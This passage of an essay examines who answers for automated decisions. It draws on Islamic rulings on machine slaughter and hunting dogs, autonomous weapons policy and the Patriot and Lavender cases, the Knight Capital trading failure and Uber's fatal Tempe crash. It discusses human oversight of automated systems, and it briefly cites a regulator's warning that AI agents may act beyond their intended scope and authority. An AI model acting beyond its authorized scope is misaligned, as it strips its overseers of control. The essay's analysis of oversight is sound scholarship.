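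Hiring more reciters doesn't resolve Wahaajuddin's objection, which is that the people reciting are not doing the killing. Maple Lodge Farms, a Canadian producer whose description he quotes, keeps a spare Muslim slaughterman on hand so that someone is always reciting the blessing live. Its certifier, the Canadian Halal Food Certifying Agency, maintains that the meat is entirely halal and that the same people bless the birds in its hand-slaughter and automated plants. A substitute would meet Usmani's objection about the half-hour absences, but he doesn't do the killing either. Wahaajuddin wouldn't accept later birds even if the machine's operator recited over each one, because the operator would be reciting without performing a new act of slaughter.

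Another worker on the same line does have some control. According to ul Haq, the blade misses or wrongly cuts between five and ten per cent of birds, so plants post somebody just after it. Ul Haq requires this person to be a Muslim who looks at every bird, kills the ones the blade missed, and says God's name over each of those. If the blade has killed a bird by cutting it in the stomach, the plant must take it off the line. This worker doesn't approve any cut in advance and mostly just looks, but without him unlawful meat would go on sale. Ul Haq accepts one invocation for a run of the machine, provided that the operator has gathered and intended all the birds in it, but he still wants a person to check each bird afterwards.

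A hospital could divide the work in the same way. The director would approve the software once, and someone with the power to move a patient would check each ranking for obvious mistakes. The comparison fails if mistakes are hard to see. A worker can tell at a glance that a chicken's throat is uncut, but a patient the software has ranked too low may look just like one it has ranked correctly.

### Whose act is the cut?

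Those who disagree about the invocations assume that the machine's cut can count as a person's act. Ibn Adam describes three views among South Asian muftis.

Mufti Mahmood of Pakistan held that the operator only removes a barrier. The electricity was already there, the open switch was holding it back, and pressing the button lets it through. The electricity then does the killing. People who share this view offer two comparisons:

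- A non-Muslim holds a knife to an animal, and somebody is restraining his hand. A Muslim says God's name and frees the hand, and the non-Muslim makes the cut.
- A knife hangs from a rope above an animal's throat. A Muslim says God's name and cuts the rope, and the knife falls.

They say that in both cases the Muslim has removed an obstacle and something else has killed the animal. If they are right, meat from an automated line can never be lawful, no matter how many times the operator says God's name.

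Mufti Rasheed Ahmed answered that the operator applies a tool to the animal. A barrier can only hold back a cause that already exists, as the rope holds back a knife that already has weight. When the machine is off, the current has no path, and pressing the button creates one by joining two pieces of metal. Ibn Adam illustrates the difference with a fire spreading along the ground. Lifting away a metal sheet in its path removes a barrier, while laying fresh fuel in front of it makes it advance. For Rasheed Ahmed, the operator is like the person who lays the fuel. The distinction is a fine one, and an electrician might object that an open switch already has a voltage across it, just as the knife already has weight.

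Khalid Saifullah, one of the Indian scholars who sided with Qasmi, doesn't need the distinction. He starts from the maxim that when a direct actor (mubashir) and an indirect cause (mutasabbib) are both present, jurists normally attribute the act to the direct actor. On the poultry line, the direct actor is the electric current. It is lifeless and no ruling can apply to it, so the ruling falls on the human who switched it on. Ul Haq states the general principle that if jurists cannot attribute an act to its immediate doer, they attribute it to the next person who caused it. AbuTaleb and colleagues would not call the current an actor at all, but they too would look for the human behind it.

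This argument could fill the gap in al-Mawardi's scheme, where nobody answers for the judgments of a machine that replaces the vizier. If the hospital's software is as lifeless as the current, Khalid Saifullah's principle would attribute its rankings to the humans who set it to work. But he was deciding whether people could eat the chicken, and counting as the slaughterer doesn't make someone blameworthy. A study from Al-Azhar University in Cairo, *Liability for Harm Resulting from the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, draws on the rules about who pays when an animal or a legally dependent person causes damage. Those rules are closer to the hospital's case because they concern harm to somebody else.

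The principle is also unclear about which human it refers to when several people took part. Mahmoud Hashemi Shahroudi, a Shia jurist whose work the Encyclopedia of Contemporary Jurisprudence summarises, gives a clearer answer. He attributes an act to a person if no other will comes between that person's decision and the result, however long the result takes. This test treats the two comparisons on Mufti Mahmood's side, the man with the knife and the falling knife, differently because only the man has a will of his own.

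Hashemi Shahroudi considers the slaughterer to be the person who performs the last human step. If workers load the birds before the machine starts, the slaughterer is the person who starts it. If the machine is already running, the slaughterer is the worker who fastens each bird to it, and he says God's name as he does so. Since he handles each bird anyway, repeating the invocation need not slow the line much.

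This works well for deciding who should say the words, but it would be a poor way to decide who answers for an AI system. In the hospital, the last person to act before the software ranks a patient may be a clerk who types in the patient's details. The clerk did not choose the software, doesn't understand it and cannot change it. Blaming the clerk would let the director and the developers avoid answering for their own choices.

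There is also some doubt about whether AI lacks a will in the way a blade does. *Liability for Errors Resulting from Artificial Intelligence*, published by Jordan's fatwa department on Aliftaa.jo, describes an AI machine as more than a tool in the usual sense because it can make certain decisions. If an AI system did have a will in Hashemi Shahroudi's sense, the claim that the human is the one acting would be weaker.

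### What the hunter knows about the dog

A dog is a better comparison for such a system than a blade because a dog has wants of its own. Omar Hasan Kasule, a professor of epidemiology and bioethics who chairs research ethics committees in Riyadh, made the comparison at a bioethics congress in Qatar. In *The Ethical Challenge of Human Control Loss*, Kasule (2024) relies on taskhir, the Qur'anic idea that God has placed the rest of creation under human control. He takes this to mean that tools such as computers must also remain under human control.

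Kasule thinks the hunter clearly has this control. The dog may hold the prey until he arrives, bite into the meat, or let another dog make the catch, but the hunter already knows everything it might do and which of those acts make the meat unlawful. Kasule says the same was true of older medical computers, which supported doctors' decisions and gave only answers that their programmers could predict. Newer systems learn for themselves and can propose diagnoses, drugs and surgical procedures. Kasule asks whether people can foresee everything such a machine may decide, and leaves the question open.

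Kasule doesn't discuss the limits of the hunter's knowledge. The hunter cannot predict whether the dog will catch an animal, or which one. He knows only the range of things it might do. A director who approves ranking software may have the same kind of knowledge. She cannot predict the order of the list, but she knows that the software can only put patients in order. If it started changing their prescriptions, it would be acting outside the range she knew, like a hunting dog that did something no dog does.

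Knowing the range of outputs may still not be enough. Suppose the software has learned to rank patients with incomplete records near the bottom. Its output is still a list, as expected, but the director might never have imagined that it would rank people for that reason. A hunter has seen many dogs and knows how they usually go wrong. Buyers of a new kind of AI system have no such experience, although they can gain some through testing.

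Under the hunting rule, the hunter can also check the prey for bites and look around for other dogs. If he cannot tell which dog made the catch, he leaves the meat. Usmani treats this as a general principle that meat is unlawful until proven lawful. He supports it with another of the Prophet's rulings, that a hunter who finds his prey drowned must not eat it, because he cannot know whether the water or the arrow killed it. A hospital that applied the same principle would ignore a ranking whenever it couldn't establish how the software had produced it, which might be most of the time with a system that learns.

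Kasule is less certain about what should happen when control fails. He says the programmer, the seller, the owner of the software and the physician closest to the patient might be liable for a mistake, and asks how to divide the liability if all of them are. He wants jurists to work out rulings with doctors and computing experts, and recommends caution in the meantime. If people did lose control, he would want legislators to discuss how to modify or stop unwanted developments in AI.

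The hunter's remedy is simpler because he discovers his mistake before anyone has eaten. When he finds bites in the prey, he can leave it behind, and only he is worse off. A hospital can likewise discard a bad ranking, but only if someone notices the error before doctors act on the ranking.

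## Weapons that select their own targets

A hospital can discard a bad ranking, but an army cannot undo a killing or make amends to the person it killed. That is one reason people who would let software approve loans want a human to make every decision to kill. Steve Goose, arms director of Human Rights Watch (2013), said that humans should "never delegate to machines the power to make life-and-death decisions".

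Someone who cared only about avoiding irreversible mistakes would choose machines over soldiers if the machines killed the wrong people less often, so the finality of death is not by itself a reason to prefer a human. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, argued for human control on different grounds in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He wrote that a human has to decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost, and that machines should not have power over human life because they "lack morality and mortality". Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* develops this into an argument about dignity, saying that a machine cannot grasp what a life is worth or what its loss means. Razzaq and Razzaq reach a similar conclusion from the Islamic idea of intention.

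On this view, anyone who kills a person owes that person a human judgment beforehand, no matter how accurate the weapon is. A hospital might meet such a demand by having a human review decisions when patients ask, but a person who has been killed can't ask for a review.

Heyns allowed exceptions. He objected to losing the moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible", and deliberation isn't feasible in some kinds of fighting.

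### Where the loop came from

In a 2009 plan for its unmanned aircraft, the US Air Force predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, did the most to spread such terms. It uses them to classify weapons by whether a human must order each attack, can only override it, or has no part in it.

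*Losing Humanity* uses the term "fully autonomous weapon" for out-of-the-loop weapons and for on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is so limited that the human makes no practical difference. Having a soldier watch a screen is therefore not enough to exempt a weapon from the label.

### The Patriot shootings

Armies have given up the human decision to fire most openly in missile defence. A missile may arrive within seconds, so a computer detects it, classifies it and in some modes fires at it while an operator watches. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, counts at least thirty countries with supervised weapons of this kind. These weapons attract less opposition than other autonomous weapons because their usual target is a missile with nobody on board. The danger is that the computer will mistake an aircraft for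 a missile.

The American Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The first, on 23 March, was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The second, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot, Nathan White, also died.

Humans made the final decision to fire at the Tornado. The computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's electronic identification query got no reply, and the crew had about a minute to decide. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The board also found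 that the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles in general, not the specific threats Iraq posed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed.

According to Scharre, White's death happened differently. The battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby. The officer in charge ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, meaning only to prepare, but the missiles launched at once because automatic mode required no further command. Both launches followed a human action, but only the crew that shot down the Tornado had decided to fire.

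A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot missile system's record in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It found that the operating procedures were largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. But in Iraq, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so almost everything in the sky was friendly. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, along with new software, displays and training.

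The second half of that recommendation matters more than it may seem, because the crew that shot down the Tornado could already hold fire. They lacked a reason to doubt the computer and enough information to act on that doubt, and another approval step would have provided neither. The army had trained people into something close to what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other evidence.

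### Tracking and tracing

If a crew can approve a shot and still have so little control over it, control must involve more than approval. Campaigners at the British group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the weapons debate in 2013, and for several years nobody defined it very precisely. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) offered a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control what they do when their acts come from a process that responds to reasons and is their own. A system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

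- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

"System" here includes the people and procedures around the machine. Neither condition requires a human to approve each act. In principle, a weapon could meet both while nobody is watching it, and could fail both even when a soldier fires it.

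In the Tornado case, the people who deployed the battery had reason to destroy missiles that threatened their troops and to spare allied aircraft. The computer classified targets by features of flight that a missile and a descending jet can share, so it recommended a shot that everyone involved had reason to prevent. A single error could be bad luck and would not prove that tracking had failed, but the Defense Science Board found that the identification problem had already appeared in many training exercises, which suggests a standing defect.

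Tracing is harder to assess. The soldiers at the console knew that a launch could kill, but their training had taught them to recognise threats and not false alarms, so they didn't understand the system well enough to meet the condition. Someone more senior had seen those exercise results, and the task force was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. If one officer knew about the problem and had the authority to restrict how the batteries operated, the deaths trace back to that officer. If no officer had both the knowledge and the authority, tracing failed even though the army had a complete chain of command.

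### Twenty seconds a name

Yuval Abraham's investigation *'Lavender'* (2024), in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, suggests that human approval may not work better even when commanders have more than a minute to decide, as they usually do when drawing up lists of people to attack. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him about Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it had marked as many as 37,000. About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and found the system about 90 per cent accurate, and the army approved its sweeping use.

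One officer said that from then on he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The main check was that the target was a man. He felt he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

The Israeli military denies this. It replied that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether somebody is one. It said its information systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in the military's directives. It has described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Abraham's sources are anonymous, and they disagree with the military on the most important question here, which is whether the analysts judged anything.

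If the officers are right, every strike had a human in the loop but almost none had per-decision oversight. The sample check and the approval that followed were a form of system-level authorization. An error rate of one in ten across 37,000 names means about 3,700 people wrongly marked, and checking that a target was male would catch hardly any of them. Whoever approved the system after seeing that error rate had accepted errors on roughly that scale before any officer spent 20 seconds reviewing a target. The decision to approve the system needs more explanation than the officer's approval of a strike, although people often blame the person closest to the machine.

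### Judgment without approving each shot

American policy does not require a human to approve each shot. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced the 2012 version. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention.

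The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises members of Congress, explains that the human judgment required concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A human must assess the surroundings, decide to deploy the weapon, and determine that its use complies with the law of war, the safety rules and the rules of engagement. The weapon may then operate by itself.

The directive also requires earlier approvals. Unless a weapon is exempt, three senior officials, including the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they don't target people. The directive is a fairly complete example of system-level authorization because designated officials approve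 the weapon and a commander decides on each deployment.

People have misread the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons from the start. Human Rights Watch took the 2012 version to require, for the time being, a human in the loop for lethal force. This belief is widespread, but the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Officials have added to the confusion. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a Pentagon official gave assurances that a human is always in the loop and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with software. The chain of command could be responsible even if a human were not always in the loop.

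The word "appropriate" weakens the directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* points out that it has no clear definition. A vague standard can fit both a missile defence and a strike on a town, and makes it hard to show that any particular commander exercised too little judgment.

Software that produces target lists may fall outside the definition of a weapon, because it only recommends whom to attack and fires nothing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026, proposes treating software that selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

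### Has the commander judged enough?

Defenders of autonomous weapons say that a commander who sets the target, the place and the time has already made the human decision. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two American experts on the law of war, argued similarly in *Out of the Loop*, a reply to Human Rights Watch. They said that people program the weapon, and that the person who decides to launch it has considered what it will attack and which civilians it may endanger, and answers for the launch.

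Ordinary warfare gives this reply considerable force. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it and doesn't judge each soldier separately. A rule that nobody may be killed without an individual human judgment would outlaw artillery, and few supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons want that.

But the gunner has at least judged this trench on this afternoon. A weapon that searches an area for hours may find people who weren't there when the commander approved the attack, or soldiers who have since started to surrender. The more that can change between the approval and the killing, the less the commander has judged. If she sends a weapon against a column of tanks in empty desert for ten minutes, she has more or less judged the attack. If she leaves it over a town for a week with instructions to kill armed men, she has approved a policy and left the weapon to apply it. She then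 resembles the hunter who releases his dog without knowing which deer it will take. The jurists could accept that in hunting because a deer, unlike a person, is not owed an individual judgment.

The International Committee of the Red Cross took a similar position in 2021, recommending a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed human supervision and limits on the types of target and the area and duration of use. Under these rules, a person would have to judge each decision to kill people deliberately, while the destruction of tanks and missiles could be authorized at something closer to the system level.

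Schmitt and Thurnher have a good answer to the complaint that nobody would be responsible. Their answer to Heyns, who was making a demand on behalf of the person killed, is weaker.

### Geneva and Washington in late 2026

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned before the convention's November 2026 review conference that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Halfway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

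Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. They will keep talking until 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Russia as the country that blocked formal negotiations.

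The argument in Washington has been over who may set limits on the military's use of AI. Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

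On 5 June Trump told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In a letter to Hegseth a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a former Marine, warned that weaker safeguards and hurried reviews could lead to friendly fire, which killed the Tornado's crew and Nathan White.

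The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Its plans for using such weapons are still moving quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the new command to begin operating. The article doesn't mention a revised directive. The Senate draft that the Arms Control Association describes would require supervision of autonomous weapons, a way to stop them, and records of their use. Those terms would put a human on the loop, able to stop a weapon but not required to approve each of its decisions.

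## Automated trading and the Knight Capital loss

Stock trading can leave even less time for a human to intervene than missile defence does, and brokers no longer expect anyone to approve each automated order. By 2010 a trading program could place more than 1,000 orders a second. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, described a hypothetical malfunction in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). A program repeatedly places an order for 300 shares at $20, and nobody notices for two minutes. By then it has placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A person who spent three seconds approving each order would need 100 hours.

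In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), Emre Kazim, co-chief executive of the AI governance company Holistic AI, argues from speeds like these that people cannot supervise fast AI systems one decision at a time. He says people should set the rules and thresholds and let other AI systems monitor them. Accountability then "moves up the stack" to the people who design the arrangement and answer for its failures. Kazim has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but he is right that these systems act too fast for people to supervise each decision.

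The argument from machine speed is weaker than it seems, though, because trading doesn't have to be so fast that nobody can approve the orders. A car must brake in a fraction of a second because the obstacle is already there, whereas exchanges could slow trading down, just as the slaughterhouse on Réunion replaced its blade with four men. Hardly anyone asks for that on grounds of accountability, probably because an order for shares isn't a decision about a person. Heyns's claim that a person is owed a human judgment therefore doesn't apply, which makes trading one of the easiest cases for system-level authorization.

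### What the market access rule requires

Before 2010, some brokers did not know what trades were going out in their names. A broker could let a hedge fund use its market identifier, the code exchanges use to tell whose order they are receiving, and the fund's orders would then bypass the broker's systems. Some brokers ran no checks on these orders, which was known as "naked" access. Others relied on the customer's assurance that it had suitable controls. The broker was still legally responsible for every trade under its identifier.

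The SEC ended naked access in November 2010 by adopting Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. A broker that trades directly on an exchange must now do the following:

- Run automatic checks that block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if it looks like a mistake.
- Keep those checks under its own direct and exclusive control, apart from some that it may allocate to another registered broker.
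- Make sure that its surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades.
- Review the controls at least once a year and document the review.
- Have its chief executive certify every year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

A machine therefore checks every order before it takes effect, using limits that people chose earlier. Baum and Laux would call those people anticipatory supervisors.

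### The morning of 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas, a broker based in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its automated router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to different exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes how the router failed.

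The fault was in a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that they had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag, or yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function that Knight meant to remove at the same time. Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

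At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't review them when they came in, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag set off Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' orders. Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, and Power Peg started running on those too.

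In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in another 74 companies, which it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

### Which duty Knight breached

The SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate since at least 14 July 2011, when brokers first had to comply with the rule. Knight had therefore been in breach for more than a year before the router failed, and would have been even if it had never failed. The SEC could not fault anyone for failing to approve the router's trades, because nobody at Knight was supposed to approve them.

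Knight's unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control blocked further orders once the account passed it. Knight also had no automatic ceiling on the whole firm's exposure. It never compared the orders leaving the router with those going in, which would have revealed that a few hundred orders had become millions.

Senior staff noticed the positions growing as soon as the market opened. They were on the loop, but their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had also given its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, by the law firm WilmerHale, recommends that other brokers have controls to halt a system that behaves abnormally.

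Kazim says human review can at best explain a machine-speed failure after the damage is done. That is true of the 4 million trades, but Knight's staff had time to catch the fault before trading began. They had almost an hour and a half to read an email that named the faulty function, and several days to check eight servers. A fixed cap on the firm's exposure, connected to the router, would also have cut the loss sharply, without a second AI to watch the first.

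Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders too. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow.

### A certificate signed in good faith

In the yearly certification he signed in March 2012, Knight's chief executive stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have stated that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed, and that he believed he was certifying compliance. He had received a report in which eight senior employees gave their own certifications, with a similar error.

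A correctly worded certificate would have been no more use on 1 August, because it would have relied on the same reviews, which had never covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The written description of Knight's controls was also still incomplete when the chief executive signed the certificate, and he knew that staff were revising it.

Oversight of a whole system can therefore be as nominal as oversight of a single decision. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds doesn't have time to judge it, while Knight's chief executive had the time but not enough information. System-level authorization is supposed to be informed, so someone has to try to make the system fail before anyone signs for it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, treats periodic testing of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's certificate.

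### Who paid and who answered

Knight agreed in October 2013 to pay $12 million, less than 3 per cent of what it had already lost. The settlement was the first time the SEC had enforced the rule, according to its settlement announcement (SEC 2013). NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases, also lists a censure, an order to commit no further violations, and an independent consultant to review compliance.

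The SEC charged and penalized only the firm, not the technician who missed the server or the chief executive, whose certificate it found defective. Leaving the technician out seems right, because Knight should have had someone check the work. It is harder to see why the chief executive did not have to answer publicly, since the rule identified him as the person who had authorized the system, and the SEC itself describes the certification as a way to assign responsibility to senior management.

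The case helps with one objection to system-level authorization, that approving a system is a different act from making each of its decisions. For trading, American law largely avoids this problem by making the broker responsible for every trade under its identifier, however careful the broker has been. A broker with excellent controls and very bad luck would still have had to deal with the unwanted shares, though it might not have faced a penalty.

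This works partly because money can compensate for most trading losses, and because most of this loss fell on Knight itself. But in 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of trading and contributed to price moves of over 5 per cent, so some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones. A broker whose own capital is at risk has a strong reason to supervise its machines, although Knight left the old code on its servers even with $460 million at stake. A hospital that ranks a patient too low doesn't suffer the harm itself, so it may need more outside pressure.

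Regulators have since made it easier to identify the people behind a trading program. A 2016 rule cited in FINRA's guidance requires brokers' staff to register if they design, develop or significantly modify trading algorithms.

### Islamic finance and software that trades

A trading program that learns may sell a client's assets without instructions because it predicts that prices will fall. *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence* (Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues, 2026), a University of Malaya study, examines who is responsible for such a sale. Under Islamic law, the parties to a contract need legal capacity (ahliyyah), which software lacks. The study quotes a standard from AAOIFI, a Bahrain-based body that sets rules for Islamic finance, which also requires an agent to have the legal capacity to act for the client. Software therefore cannot be an agent in the way a human broker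 can.

Zulkepli and colleagues reject a comparison between software and a child, who has some legal capacity but needs a guardian, because a child is a person who will grow into full responsibility and software is not. The comparison might have been a reason to return to human approval of individual trades, since a child old enough to understand a transaction may make limited deals with the guardian's approval. Like AbuTaleb and colleagues, they treat AI as a tool and attribute its acts to whoever designs, owns or uses it.

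Responsibility for autonomous transactions therefore stays with "accountable human or legal entities". Knight's payment as a firm would seem to satisfy this conclusion, since a company is a legal entity, but the moral question would still concern the people who ran it. A company can owe compensation, but it isn't a mukallaf and cannot sin or answer to God for a trust. The study calls the division of liability among designers, owners and users contentious and doesn't settle it.

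Power Peg was ordinary code that Knight's engineers could have read and tested, and it failed because they didn't. The case therefore doesn't quite fit as a warning about opaque automated systems, which is how Zulkepli and colleagues cite it. Their concern that software may exceed the client's mandate fits newer systems better.

### AI agents that place trades

FINRA raised the same concern in January 2026, warning that AI agents might act beyond their intended scope and authority, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). FINRA created no new duties, and in its *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026) it reminds brokers that the existing rules apply whatever technology they use. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider where to have a human in the loop, and leaves the choice to them. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets,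 and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), SEC chairman Paul Atkins said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy".

His principle is less helpful when the customer deploys the tool. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood announced that customers could connect AI agents from other companies to their accounts. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reports that the agents can buy and sell shares without the customer approving each trade, though the customer is notified of each one. An agent can spend only what the customer has put in a separate account, according to Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026). This limit is a simple example of the preset permissions that developers give many AI agents.

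Robinhood (2026) tells customers that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents and that they assume all the risk. The customer therefore has to set the limit, read the alerts and bear the loss. Knight had a compliance department and a technology team to help with these jobs. Al-Mawardi thought only a capable person could choose capable deputies, and few amateur investors could test a trading agent properly. The market access rule still applies to any broker that sends the agent's orders to an exchange, but its checks would not catch an agent that misunderstood its instructions and bought a normal quantity of the wrong share.

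Seven Democratic members of Congress, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to Atkins in June to ask whether a broker keeps its usual duties when a customer uses someone else's agent, and what the agent's developer owes the customer. They also asked whether the SEC had required order-size limits or trade approval procedures, and whether agents trained on similar data might all trade the same way at once. Separate authorizations might not prevent that last danger, because the agents could cause a crash together even if each customer set sensible limits.

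Nobody has settled who counts as the investment adviser when an AI agent recommends or makes a trade. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) lists the developer, the platform and the firm that licenses the tool as candidates, and says the SEC may decide case by case through enforcement.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has also declined to propose AI-specific rules. It is relying partly on its Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives accountable for the parts of a firm they run, according to Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived*. Under such a regime, a regulator could ask a particular executive to justify letting customers' agents into the market, even if nobody at the broker had chosen the agents or seen their orders in advance.

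## Self-driving cars and the person behind the wheel

Robinhood's customers answer for trading agents that few of them could supervise properly. Uber gave an employee a similar job, supervising a self-driving test car on public roads, and in 2018 the car hit and killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the employee but not the company. Britain has since passed a law that makes a company answer for how an approved car drives itself.

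### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

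| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | The system reclassifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | It now detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
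| 1.2 | It detects a bicycle directly in the car's path, and holds off braking for one second | Looking down, then up at the road |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | It disengages | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Its sensors had detected her in good time, but the system discarded her previous positions each time it reclassified her, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing. The system's designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

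They had also restricted its brakes. If avoiding a crash required hard braking, the system waited one second, in case the danger was a false alarm or the driver took over. It didn't alert the driver when this second began. It then braked firmly only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, although harder braking might have made the impact less severe.

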